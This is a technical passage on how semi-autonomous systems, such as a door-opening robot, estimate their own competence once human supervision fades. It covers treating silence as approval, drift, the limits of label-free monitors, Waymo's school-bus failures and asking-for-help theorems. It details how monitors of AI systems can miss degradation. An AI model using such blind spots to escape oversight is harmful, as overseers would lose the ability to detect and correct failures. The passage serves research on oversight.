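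The robot's most attentive supervisor corresponds to the lenient judge. If that supervisor watches 90 of every 100 openings, the records are enough to test any rule that has the robot act alone only at doors among those 90, but they contain nothing about the other 10. Once everyone has stopped watching, there is no attentive supervisor to start from.

Agreement among experts can fill some of the gaps that reweighting leaves. In their 2018 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues first estimate how likely people are to make the decision that reveals the outcome. Where this probability is below a small limit (5 percent in their tests), they treat the experts' decision as if it were the outcome. They can then reweight the other cases. They tested this method on hotline calls about 47,305 children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where nobody sees what an investigation would have led to if the call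 worker decides against one.

On the real data, the added labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the workers screened out few calls with near certainty. The method helped much more on a partly artificial version of the data, in which the confident decisions to screen out were correct by design. This supports the method where experts are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that experts may instead agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out.

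Applied to the door robot, the method would treat every supervisor's willingness to leave light doors to the robot as evidence that it opens them well. This evidence is weaker than the hotline decisions, because a call worker at least considers each call, while supervisors who gave permission last spring have not looked at today's openings.

Differences between decision-makers can also serve as a natural experiment if cases are assigned to them almost at random. Suppose the company assigns two supervisors to shifts at random. One watches 80 percent of openings, and 76 percent of all openings on those shifts are both watched and good. The other watches 40 percent, and 39 percent of all openings are both watched and good. The worst-case formula gives a range for the true rate of 0.76 to 0.96 from the first supervisor's shifts and 0.39 to 0.99 from the second's. Because both supervisors face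 the same mix of doors, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.76 and 0.96.

Chen and colleagues show when such data gives an exact answer. If $J$ stands for the supervisor on duty, the formula for openings with the same recorded features is

$$p=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(ZY,\,J)}{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,\,J)}=\frac{0.76-0.39}{0.80-0.40}=0.925.$$

The more attentive supervisor adds 40 observed openings per 100, and 37 of those are good, a rate of 0.925. That rate holds for all openings only if the unrecorded features that attract the extra attention are unrelated to the robot's success. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong and give ranges for cases where it fails. Here, the more attentive supervisor would probably add the doubtful openings, so 0.925 would be too low for openings overall.

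Many studies of judges also assume that a judge who is stricter overall tends to be stricter toward each defendant. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* argues that one version of this assumption, called average monotonicity, fails when evidence of guilt and innocence is equally informative and judges hold no strong presumptions. Similarly, one supervisor may watch more openings than another overall but fewer at night. If neither supervisor watches any openings, $Z$ is always zero and the formula gives 0/0.

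A randomized trial can settle some comparisons even when the success rate is unknown. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues on trials in which people make decisions with or without advice from an AI system. Such a trial cannot reveal every outcome, but it can measure exactly how much the two groups differ in classification error.

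The same reasoning applies to supervision. Suppose a company randomly assigns its robots to one of two policies. Under the first, people watch 30 of every 100 door openings and find three bad ones, and under the second they watch 40 and find four. Random assignment gives both groups about the same total number of bad openings, so the second policy leaves about one fewer unseen per 100, whether the total is five or 25. This assumes that robots open doors equally well whether or not people are watching.

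For an AI system that would make decisions alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues can only give a range. It comes from what D'Amour calls an ambiguous set, such as the loan applicants whom officers refused but the AI would accept. With one group of officers and no further information about the applicants, the range for the difference in risk has a width of

$$(1+\ell)\,\Pr(\text{officers refuse, AI accepts}),$$

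where $\ell$ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to that of lending to a bad one. If 12 percent of applicants are in the ambiguous set and both errors cost the same, the width is 0.24. A trial with two groups of officers can narrow it further, by taking the repaid loans from one group and the defaults from the other. The resulting range is tighter than one based only on the most lenient group, as in contraction.

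For a robot, the ambiguous set contains the openings that a new policy would leave to it and that nobody watches under the present policy. A supervised robot has a small ambiguous set, so its designers can learn a lot before they give it more freedom. If the robot already acts alone, the set contains everything it does.

Work from 2026 extends these methods without removing that limit. Liu and colleagues show that an algorithm can sometimes be replaced with one that is better whatever the missing outcomes are. Their result uses particular measures of accuracy and fairness, and it ranks two algorithms without establishing how accurate either is. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates how much worse a medical model might perform on the whole population than on the selected patients in its data. In simulations, the bound was valid on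 average with reasonable sample sizes and modest selection. Aggressive selection could violate its assumptions, and selection is most aggressive when people see none of a system's autonomous actions.

### Silence counted as success

These methods at least keep missing outcomes separate from good ones. A system that treats the absence of an override as approval fills each gap with a success:

$$Y = Z\,Y^* + (1-Z).$$

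The door robot began working unsupervised with Beta(48,2), which put its estimated success rate at 0.96. Suppose its true success rate then falls to 0.80 because its gripper wears down. Over six days it opens 600 doors, about 120 of them badly. Nobody is there to object, so it counts all 600 as good. Its distribution becomes Beta(648,2), with a mean of 0.997. If a person had judged all 600 openings, the distribution would be about Beta(528,122), with a mean of 0.812, and the robot would have lost its permission to work unsupervised.

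The silence also makes the error harder to correct. Before the six days, four bad reports in a row would have brought the mean below 0.90. Afterward, it would take 71. If a supervisor came back and rejected the next 50 openings, the mean would still be high enough for the robot to act alone.

If the robot ignored the silent openings, its estimate would stay at 0.96. That estimate is also wrong, but the robot would not become more certain of it, and four bad reports would still be enough.

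Bayes' rule shows how much a silent opening should count. Let $q$ be the probability that a person notices a bad opening and overrides it. The probability of silence is then

$$\Pr(\text{silence}\mid p) = 1-q\,(1-p).$$

If a supervisor catches every bad opening, $q$ is 1 and the expression reduces to $p$, so silence counts as a full success. If nobody is watching, $q$ is 0 and silence is certain whatever the value of $p$, so the robot has no reason to change its estimate. With $q$ at 0.25, lowering the success rate from 0.96 to 0.80 lowers the probability of silence only from 0.99 to 0.95, so each silent opening is only slight evidence of good work. To use this formula, the system needs a record of whether anyone was watching, which an entry of "no feedback" doesn't show.

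The feedback profile in a competence-aware system predicts how likely a human is to override the system. This prediction can stay accurate even when nobody is present, because the probability of an override is then zero. But a designer or planner would be wrong to treat a low probability of an override as a high probability of good work.

People also fill in outcomes they never see. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, gave participants feedback on only some of their decisions and found that this did not impair their performance. The participants reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task rather than simply storing the outcomes they had observed. Three later experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* supported the idea that people remember a trial without feedback as having had the outcome they thought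 most likely.

Guessing the missing outcomes can protect people from a biased sample. An employer who never sees how rejected applicants would have performed can still assume that most of them would have done worse than those who were hired. But a guess is only as good as the knowledge behind it. The door robot estimates that each opening has a 96 percent chance of being good, so its best guess is always a success. If it filled every gap that way, it would record 600 successes and again arrive at 0.997.

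The robot could instead add 0.96 of a good opening and 0.04 of a bad one each time. The mean would stay at 0.96, but the distribution would become much narrower because the robot would be counting its own forecast as new evidence.

### Why overestimates last

Missing labels affect some estimation errors more than others. Suppose a robot with a true success rate of 0.95 unluckily has two bad openings in its first 10. Its estimated success rate is 0.75, so people keep supervising it and providing labels. If its later results match its true rate, the estimate reaches 0.90 after 36 more openings. The underestimate uses some human time, and the labels collected in that time correct it.

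A robot with a true rate of 0.80 may have a lucky start instead. If permission depends only on the mean, eight good openings in a row are enough, and this robot has a 17 percent chance of succeeding on its first eight doors. If people keep supervising it until it qualifies, the chance that it ever reaches the threshold is about 23 percent. They then stop watching, and the overestimate remains. Requiring at least 48 openings, as the door robot's supervisor did, makes such luck rarer but doesn't correct the overestimates that still occur.

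The opposite pattern is better known. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one. Someone who has a bad first meal at a good restaurant may never go back and learn that the meal was unusual, while someone who has a lucky first meal at a bad restaurant returns and soon learns that it is bad. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners who avoid options with low estimates correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

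The direction depends on which choice hides the outcome.

| Setting | Choice that reveals the outcome | Choice that hides it | Error that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Go back | Stay away | Quality rated too low |
| Bail | Release | Detain | Risk rated too high |
| Loan | Lend | Refuse | Risk rated too high |
| Semi-autonomous system | Involve a person | Act alone | Competence rated too high |

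In the first three settings, caution hides the outcome, so the errors that last lead to missed opportunities. A bank keeps turning away good borrowers, for example, but finds out about the bad loans it makes. When a semi-autonomous system is cautious, it brings in a person who can supply a label, so the errors that last are those that leave it acting alone where it performs badly.

Denrell's later work also covers learners that sample a poorly rated option less often but don't avoid it completely. A robot can have the corresponding problem even if it still sometimes involves a person. If it involves a person at half of all doors when its estimate is low and at one door in 100 when its estimate is high, it will need about 50 times as many openings to correct an overestimate as to correct an underestimate of the same size.

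Across a fleet, this concentrates the overestimates among the robots that act alone. Suppose a company has 100 robots, half with a true success rate of 0.95 and half with 0.80, and lets each one work alone as soon as its mean estimate reaches 0.90. All 50 of the better robots will eventually qualify, along with about 11 of the others. Roughly one in six of the robots working alone has a true rate of 0.80, and the company has no human feedback to distinguish those 11 from the rest.

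## How a competence estimate goes out of date without anyone noticing

A lucky robot's estimate is wrong from the day it starts working alone, but an estimate that is accurate that day can also become wrong later, because the true rate of good openings changes while the recorded openings stay the same. *Drift* is a change in the surroundings, the system or the supervisor's standards that makes old feedback misleading.

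### Four sources of drift

Sometimes the surroundings change. A contractor might replace half the door frames on campus with softer wood, and a push that used to leave no mark now leaves one. Weather can change a car's surroundings too. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its cars because on faster roads they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A car's record from dry months contains little evidence about how it handles flooded lanes.

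The system itself can also change. A gripper wears down, or a software update unintentionally alters behavior. Many software agents depend on a model that another company hosts, and *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) points out that the vendor can change such a model without changing its name. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that always recommended non-stop flights first, but only does so some of the time after an unannounced update. The change causes no errors, so a monitor that tracks only errors and response times doesn't detect it.

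Human standards can change while everything else stays the same. A new building manager may object to scuffs that the last one ignored, and the robot's true rate of satisfactory openings then falls at once. Zhang and Esposito measured how much scores can depend on the reviewer in a study of an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of recordings differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. The raw scores leveled off when the stricter one joined, but after adjusting for the reviewer, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026.

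Trust can also change the mix of tasks, because people give harder jobs to a system that works well. The robot that opened 98 percent of light doors and 70 percent of heavy ones had an overall rate of 92.4 percent when a fifth of its doors were heavy. If the staff are pleased with it and send it to an older building, so that half its doors are heavy, its overall rate falls to 84 percent, even though it is as good at each kind of door as before. Similarly, a car with a good record on city streets will meet new problems if it is allowed on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed.

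Basich and colleagues (2022) describe the open world as non-stationary and warn that initial testing can make a system seem more competent than it is. But their convergence theorem assumes that the system's capabilities and the supervisor's response probabilities don't change. A competence-aware system keeps separate estimates for separate situations, so a new mix of doors does little harm if the system can tell heavy doors from light ones. Softer frames, a worn gripper and a stricter manager do more harm, because they change the right answer within a situation that the robot still records as the same.

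### Why the old estimate still looks sound

The door robot started working alone with Beta(48,2), which has a mean of 0.96. Its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{48\times 2}{50^2\times 51}}\approx 0.027.$$

This formula doesn't include time. If the robot leaves unwatched openings out of the estimate, a supervisor who checks it after a year and 36,500 such openings will find the same 0.96, with the same margin of 0.027, as on the first day.

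The margin correctly measures the chance variation in a sample of 48 openings, but it doesn't cover the possibility that the doors, the gripper or the manager have changed since then. If wear has lowered the true rate to 0.80, the estimate is almost six standard deviations too high. For the robot that counted 600 silent openings as successes, the standard deviation would be even smaller, about 0.002.

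### Letting the estimate age

A more honest model lets the true rate wander. Suppose it changes a little each day, up or down with no preferred direction, and that each daily change is independent of the others and has variance $\sigma^2$. The variances of independent changes add up, so after $t$ days without a label the variance of the estimate is

$$P(t)=P(0)+\sigma^2 t.$$

For the door robot, $P(0)$ is 0.027 squared, or about 0.00075. The table gives the standard deviation of its estimate for a slow and a fast rate of change.

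| Days since the last label | Typical daily change of 0.001 | Typical daily change of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 30 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.104 |
| 365 | 0.033 | 0.193 |

The mean stays at 0.96 in every row because a fall is as likely as a rise. The robot's rule uses only the mean, so the robot would never lose its permission, however old the evidence became. If the supervisor also accounted for uncertainty, by requiring a 90 percent probability that the true rate is at least 0.90, the robot would lose its permission within two weeks at the faster rate of change.

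Ageing also makes the estimate easier to correct. A Beta distribution with mean $m$ and variance $P(t)$ has counts that sum to $m(1-m)/P(t)-1$. After 30 days at the faster rate, the robot's total falls from 50 to about 9. One bad report would then lower the mean to 0.87 and end the permission, whereas at the start it would have taken four bad reports in a row.

When new labels arrive, they should count for more if the old ones have aged. In the model that Zhang and Esposito use, a review of $n$ cases reduces the variance to

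$$\left(\frac{1}{P(t)}+\frac{n}{v}\right)^{-1},$$

where $v$ is the variance of a single reading, here 0.96 × 0.04, or 0.0384. If a person reviews 20 openings after those 30 days, the old estimate gets about a third of the weight in the new one. Without ageing it would get 72 percent.

A simpler rule discounts every label by a fixed factor $\gamma$ for each day of its age. With the flat prior left as it is, the door robot's counts after $t$ days are

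$$a=1+47\gamma^t,\qquad b=1+\gamma^t.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about two weeks. The mean now drifts back toward the prior's 0.5 and drops to 0.898 on day 31, when the permission lapses even though nobody has reported a bad opening. The drawback is that the robot's estimate can never become very certain, because even with one label a day forever, the discounted labels never add up to more than 20.

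Both models need a figure for the speed of change, which can't be estimated from unlabeled openings. The designer has to guess $\sigma$ or $\gamma$, or estimate it from a period when people were still checking. Zhang and Esposito used 2,611 scored interviews in 14 batches to estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in an old evaluation is as large as the biggest change they saw from any software release. Even with that much data, they call the figure imprecise.

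The interviewing agent also changed in a few steps rather than gradually, and neither model handles steps well. Spreading a sudden change evenly over the year makes the system's estimate too uncertain in quiet months and far too certain right after an update. Adding extra variance at each known update helps, but not with updates the vendor doesn't announce.

The wandering model can also give an impossible variance. A rate with a mean of 0.96 can't have a variance above 0.0384, but at the faster speed of change, the formula exceeds that limit after about a year. Letting the log odds wander instead of the rate itself avoids this problem.

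### What a monitor can detect without labels

Designers would like to detect change from data the system still collects, rather than assume how fast it happens. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists the signals that lenders and fraud teams use while they wait months to learn whether a decision was right. Three of these also apply to the door robot, and complaints are a fourth signal.

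| Signal | What it can pick up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in inputs | New kinds of doors, more heavy doors | The same doors with worse results |
| Self-reported confidence | Doors unlike those the robot knows | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between models | Doors on which plausible models differ | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Complaints and incident reports | Damage that someone notices and reports | All other damage |

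Input shifts are easiest to use when the mix of tasks has changed. If the robot records which doors are heavy, it can calculate that its overall rate has fallen to 84 percent without any new labels. Several methods estimate performance by reweighting old labeled cases in this way. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that they commonly assume the link between features and outcomes hasn't changed. Input monitors also raise many alarms about harmless changes. Solozobov recounts a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test for a shift was highly significant, but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

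An agent's confidence rating is useful only if it falls when the agent's work gets worse. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on customer-service and general research tasks, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, so tasks rated at 80 percent confidence, for example, succeeded closer to 80 percent of the time. Agents had also generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse.

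An agent that reports 90 percent confidence in everything and succeeds 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated. But if its success rate drops to 70 percent next month and it still reports 90, someone monitoring only its reported confidence won't see the drop.

The strongest results come from measuring disagreement between versions of a model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, built a monitor called D3M, which samples many slightly different versions of a model's last layer. On familiar data, it records the largest disagreement between any version's predictions and the model's own. It then measures the same thing on each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90 percent of the familiar batches.

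Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three data sets where the model was known to perform worse: heart-disease records from other hospitals, a newly collected set of small photographs, and lymph-node slides from other hospitals. They compared it with seven other methods, including Detectron (an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data) and a test that trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm after 10 and after 50 unlabeled cases.

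| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% → 69% | 40% → 74% | 89% → 99% |
| Detectron | 24% → 82% | 37% → 83% | 97% → 96% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 15% → 98% | 3% → 4% | 11% → 59% |

No method did best everywhere. The classifier was nearly perfect on 50 heart-disease records and almost useless on the photographs. D3M's detection rate on the heart-disease records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. D3M correctly raised few alarms on several years of hospital records in which the model's performance hardly fell.

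These are good results for so few cases, but at the target false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a robot checked once a day would have about three false alarms a month. D3M's guarantees also depend on assumptions about the kind of shift, and in all three tests the inputs themselves had changed.

### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Researchers call a change in the distribution of what the system perceives, $P(x)$, *virtual drift* if the probability of each outcome given what it perceives, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. A change in $P(y\mid x)$ is *real drift*.

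Any monitor without labels calculates some number from $x$. A fixed model's confidence is calculated from $x$, and so is its disagreement with other fixed models. If $P(x)$ hasn't changed, that number has the same distribution as before, whatever has happened to the outcomes. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid \text{link changed})=\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid \text{nothing changed}).$$

If the softer door frames look the same to the robot's camera, a monitor that relies on the camera has no change to detect. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, it will catch this kind of failure 10 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. More data or a cleverer statistic won't help. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a similar result for models that rank stocks. When only the link between inputs and outcomes changes, no summary of the model's predicted errors can detect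 the change better than chance.

Solozobov demonstrated the same limit on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. When he altered the borrowers' features, a standard index of input change rose by up to 1.84. Companies often treat 0.2 as a sign of drift. The measures didn't change at all when he altered only which loans went bad, because none of them uses the outcomes. This result was guaranteed, so the experiment illustrates the limit rather than providing separate evidence for it.

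A monitor can even miss inputs that did change. One standard type scores how well each new case fits the earlier ones and checks that the new scores are spread evenly among the old. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) showed that a massive shift can leave this spread perfectly even. Later that year, Hallberg Szabadváry replaced images of handwritten digits with letters chosen to have matching scores, and the monitor didn't react (*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, 2026). Such an exact match is unlikely to arise by accident, but a partial match could still delay an alarm.

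A change in the system is easier to detect than a change in its surroundings, such as new door frames, because the owner can run old cases through the system again. *RADE* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of requests and measuring how often two successive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. This requires no labels and shows which requests to inspect, but not whether the new choice is better. It also misses cases where both versions answer but only the new answer is wrong.

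Fixed test cases go out of date too. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend regularly rerunning agents on tests that change with the world, with renamed fields, new data formats and injected faults. Otherwise, they warn, reliability may "silently degrade" as conditions diverge from those of the original test. They also argue that requirements should be stricter for agents that act without human review. Such tests still need a known right answer for each task, and only a person may be able to supply one for tasks where the agent could scratch a door frame or make an unwanted code change.

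The mathematical limit doesn't apply to complaints, because they depend on outcomes. But complaints are selective labels, since people report only some failures, and the share they report can change. If the door robot damages four doors a day and people report 5 percent of the damage, the company gets one complaint every five days. If the robot later damages 20 doors a day but people have grown used to scratches and report only 1 percent, the rate of complaints stays the same. Zhang and Esposito found that complaints about micro1's interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to complaints about technical issues. They take this as support for the direction of the improvement but not its size, since users may have become more or less willing to complain.

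### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless cars are a well-documented case of a system that got worse after an update. They are not competence-aware systems, since engineers decide where the cars may drive, rather than the system inferring this from logged approvals. But no driver is on board to brake when a car makes a mistake, so Waymo has to learn of the mistake in some other way.

Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces this failure to software released on August 20, 2025, and in wide use by mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how they predicted what other road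 users would do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way. Driving on was correct according to the software's predictions, so a confidence score based on the same predictions would probably have looked normal.

On September 22, Waymo's field monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continuing. Waymo only later identified this as the first known event of its kind. On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. A media report of that incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

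That October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause, so outsiders don't deserve sole credit for discovering the failure. The case for crediting them is stronger for the period after the repair.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. On November 20, the Austin school district's lawyers wrote to the company that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, about 1.5 times a week. According to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), five of those violations came after Waymo assured the district in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed,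 a district official told School Transportation News (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*).

By January 12, 2026, the update had been in every car for eight weeks. That morning, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Video evidence showed that the assistant's answer was wrong, but a log of the exchange alone would show only that the car had asked for help and received it.

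In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for part of that period, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. Waymo also told The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. The school-bus failure had caused no collisions by the time of the recall, so a crash rate would not have revealed it.

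The public figures don't show how often Waymo's cars fail at stopped school buses, because they leave out the encounters the cars handle correctly. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, how the company first learned of each incident, and how it monitors whether its cars obey the signals on a bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*).

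## When it is safe to let requests for help fade

A system can ask for less help over time without becoming less safe. If it can already predict what its supervisor would answer, another question takes up the supervisor's time and changes nothing. Several theorems show that a learner can ask for help with an ever smaller share of its decisions and still do almost as well as the person it asks. Some also bound the harm the learner does along the way, which the theorem for competence-aware systems does not.

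### A learner that never sees its payoffs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that makes $T$ decisions in a row. At each step $t$, the learner sees an input $x_t$ that describes the situation, then either picks an action $y_t$ or asks a supervisor (a "mentor" in the paper), who shows what they would do.

The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that decision without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. The learner never sees its payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

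The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs, which shrinks quickly over many decisions. With a payoff of 0.999 each time, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions is only 37 percent. The learner's *regret* is the difference between the supervisor's chance and its own on the same inputs:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

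where $\pi$ is the supervisor's policy, a fixed rule that gives one action for each input. Plaut and colleagues want the regret and the share of decisions that need a question both to approach zero as $T$ grows. Most learning theory asks only for the average loss per decision to approach zero, which still allows any number of disasters in a long enough run.

### Why questions can't fade in every setting

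Without further conditions, a learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than $T$ is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the supervisor never would. To illustrate the proof, suppose the door robot has to choose between a firm push, which can shatter a glass panel, and a gentle one, which can let the door swing back onto someone. The doors differ in one feature, such as weight, on a scale from 0 to 1.

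If we divide this scale into 10,000 equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide whether a firm or a gentle push is right, an answer about one section gives no information about the others. The right push is always safe, while the risk of the wrong push rises steadily from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, an average of 1 in 40,000.

If the robot asks 1,000 questions over a million doors, at least 9,000 sections never get an answer. The robot has to guess in those sections, so it pushes the wrong way at about 450,000 doors. The small risks from these wrong pushes add up to 11.25, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

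In the general proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of decisions. The robot then gets no answer for most sections, and it visits each one often enough for the risks to accumulate. Knowing all the inputs in advance wouldn't help the robot.

### What makes fading possible

The positive theorem rules out this construction by requiring the supervisor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs for which every way of assigning one of two actions to each input matches some policy in the class. The class of rules of the form "push firmly above a certain weight" has a VC dimension of 1. Either push is possible at a single door, depending on the threshold, but no threshold gives a firm push at a light door and a gentle push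 at a heavier one. The class of possible policies for the coin-toss doors has a VC dimension of 10,000, which grows without limit as the run gets longer.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that they are drawn at random and never concentrated too heavily on a few cases. If an opponent could choose every input, the class would need a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This stricter requirement limits how many mistakes the opponent can force on a good learner that sees every answer.

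The theorem also needs *local generalization*, which means that advice for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The left side is the change in safety at door $x$ if the robot uses the supervisor's action for door $x'$. On the right, $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between the two doors' descriptions, and $L$ limits how fast the risk can rise with that distance. If $L$ is 0.5 and the descriptions are 0.02 apart, using the action for $x'$ at door $x$ adds at most 1 percentage point of risk.

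Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero. It starts with equally weighted candidate policies and asks for help in two cases.

First, the robot asks for help at random with a fixed probability $p$. Each answer lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. This limits how often the robot acts differently from the supervisor.

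When the system doesn't ask at random, it draws a candidate, favoring those with more weight, and checks whether the proposed action is familiar by looking for a stored answer in which the supervisor took the same action at a similar door. If the closest match is too different, the system asks the supervisor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise, it acts alone. The check limits how dangerous each wrong action can be.

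For example, suppose the supervisor has pushed firmly at a door of weight 0.800 and gently at one of weight 0.400, and that doors count as similar if their weights are within 0.01 of each other. At a door of weight 0.805, the robot may push firmly without asking. If the candidate action is a gentle push, the robot asks, because the nearest door that the supervisor pushed gently differs in weight by 0.405.

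In a run of known length, the chance $p$ of a random question stays constant. The designer sets $p$ from the planned number of decisions, and a longer run allows a smaller value. With one feature, $p$ is about 32 percent for 1,000 doors and 10 percent for a million, while the distance within which answers count as similar shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001.

### When an action changes what comes next

In the 2024 model, the learner and the supervisor face the same inputs. But a robot that takes a wrong turn may meet situations that its supervisor would have avoided. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to this case. Its learner has to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, and it cannot start again.

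They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A learner can't find out which is which by trying them, but a supervisor can show the learner which one to take. Regret now compares the rewards on the learner's path with those on the path the supervisor would have taken from the same start.

The proof has three steps. The first starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives every correct answer, and shows that the algorithm still works if it receives only a random sample of them. The second adds the familiarity test, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. The third shows that the regret in rewards is at most $T+1$ times the regret in avoiding catastrophe. Intuitively, a fatal mistake can lose at most all the rewards in the run, so if such mistakes become rare enough, the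 average loss per decision approaches zero.

The conditions are much the same as before. The questions fade very slowly if the inputs have many features. The table gives the probability of a random question in a run of a million decisions, using the settings from each paper's theorem. It does not include the additional questions the system asks about unfamiliar inputs.

| Number of features | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
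|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 50 | 93% | 87% |

With 50 features, the robot would still ask about most doors. The theorem is correct, but it gives little practical support for leaving a camera-equipped robot alone after a few months. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" in such cases and the algorithm as not ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly, which is still an open problem. Earlier answers in an existing data set could reduce the number of questions considerably.

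### Running out of things to learn

Earlier work reaches similar conclusions using a different method. The learners in that work keep a set of hypotheses about the world or the supervisor, and they ask for help less as the answers show which hypotheses are right.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses. It also assumes that the supervisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The learner acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the supervisor might take the same action. If the learner plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on its number of questions only doubles, while the bound on its total regret rises eightfold.

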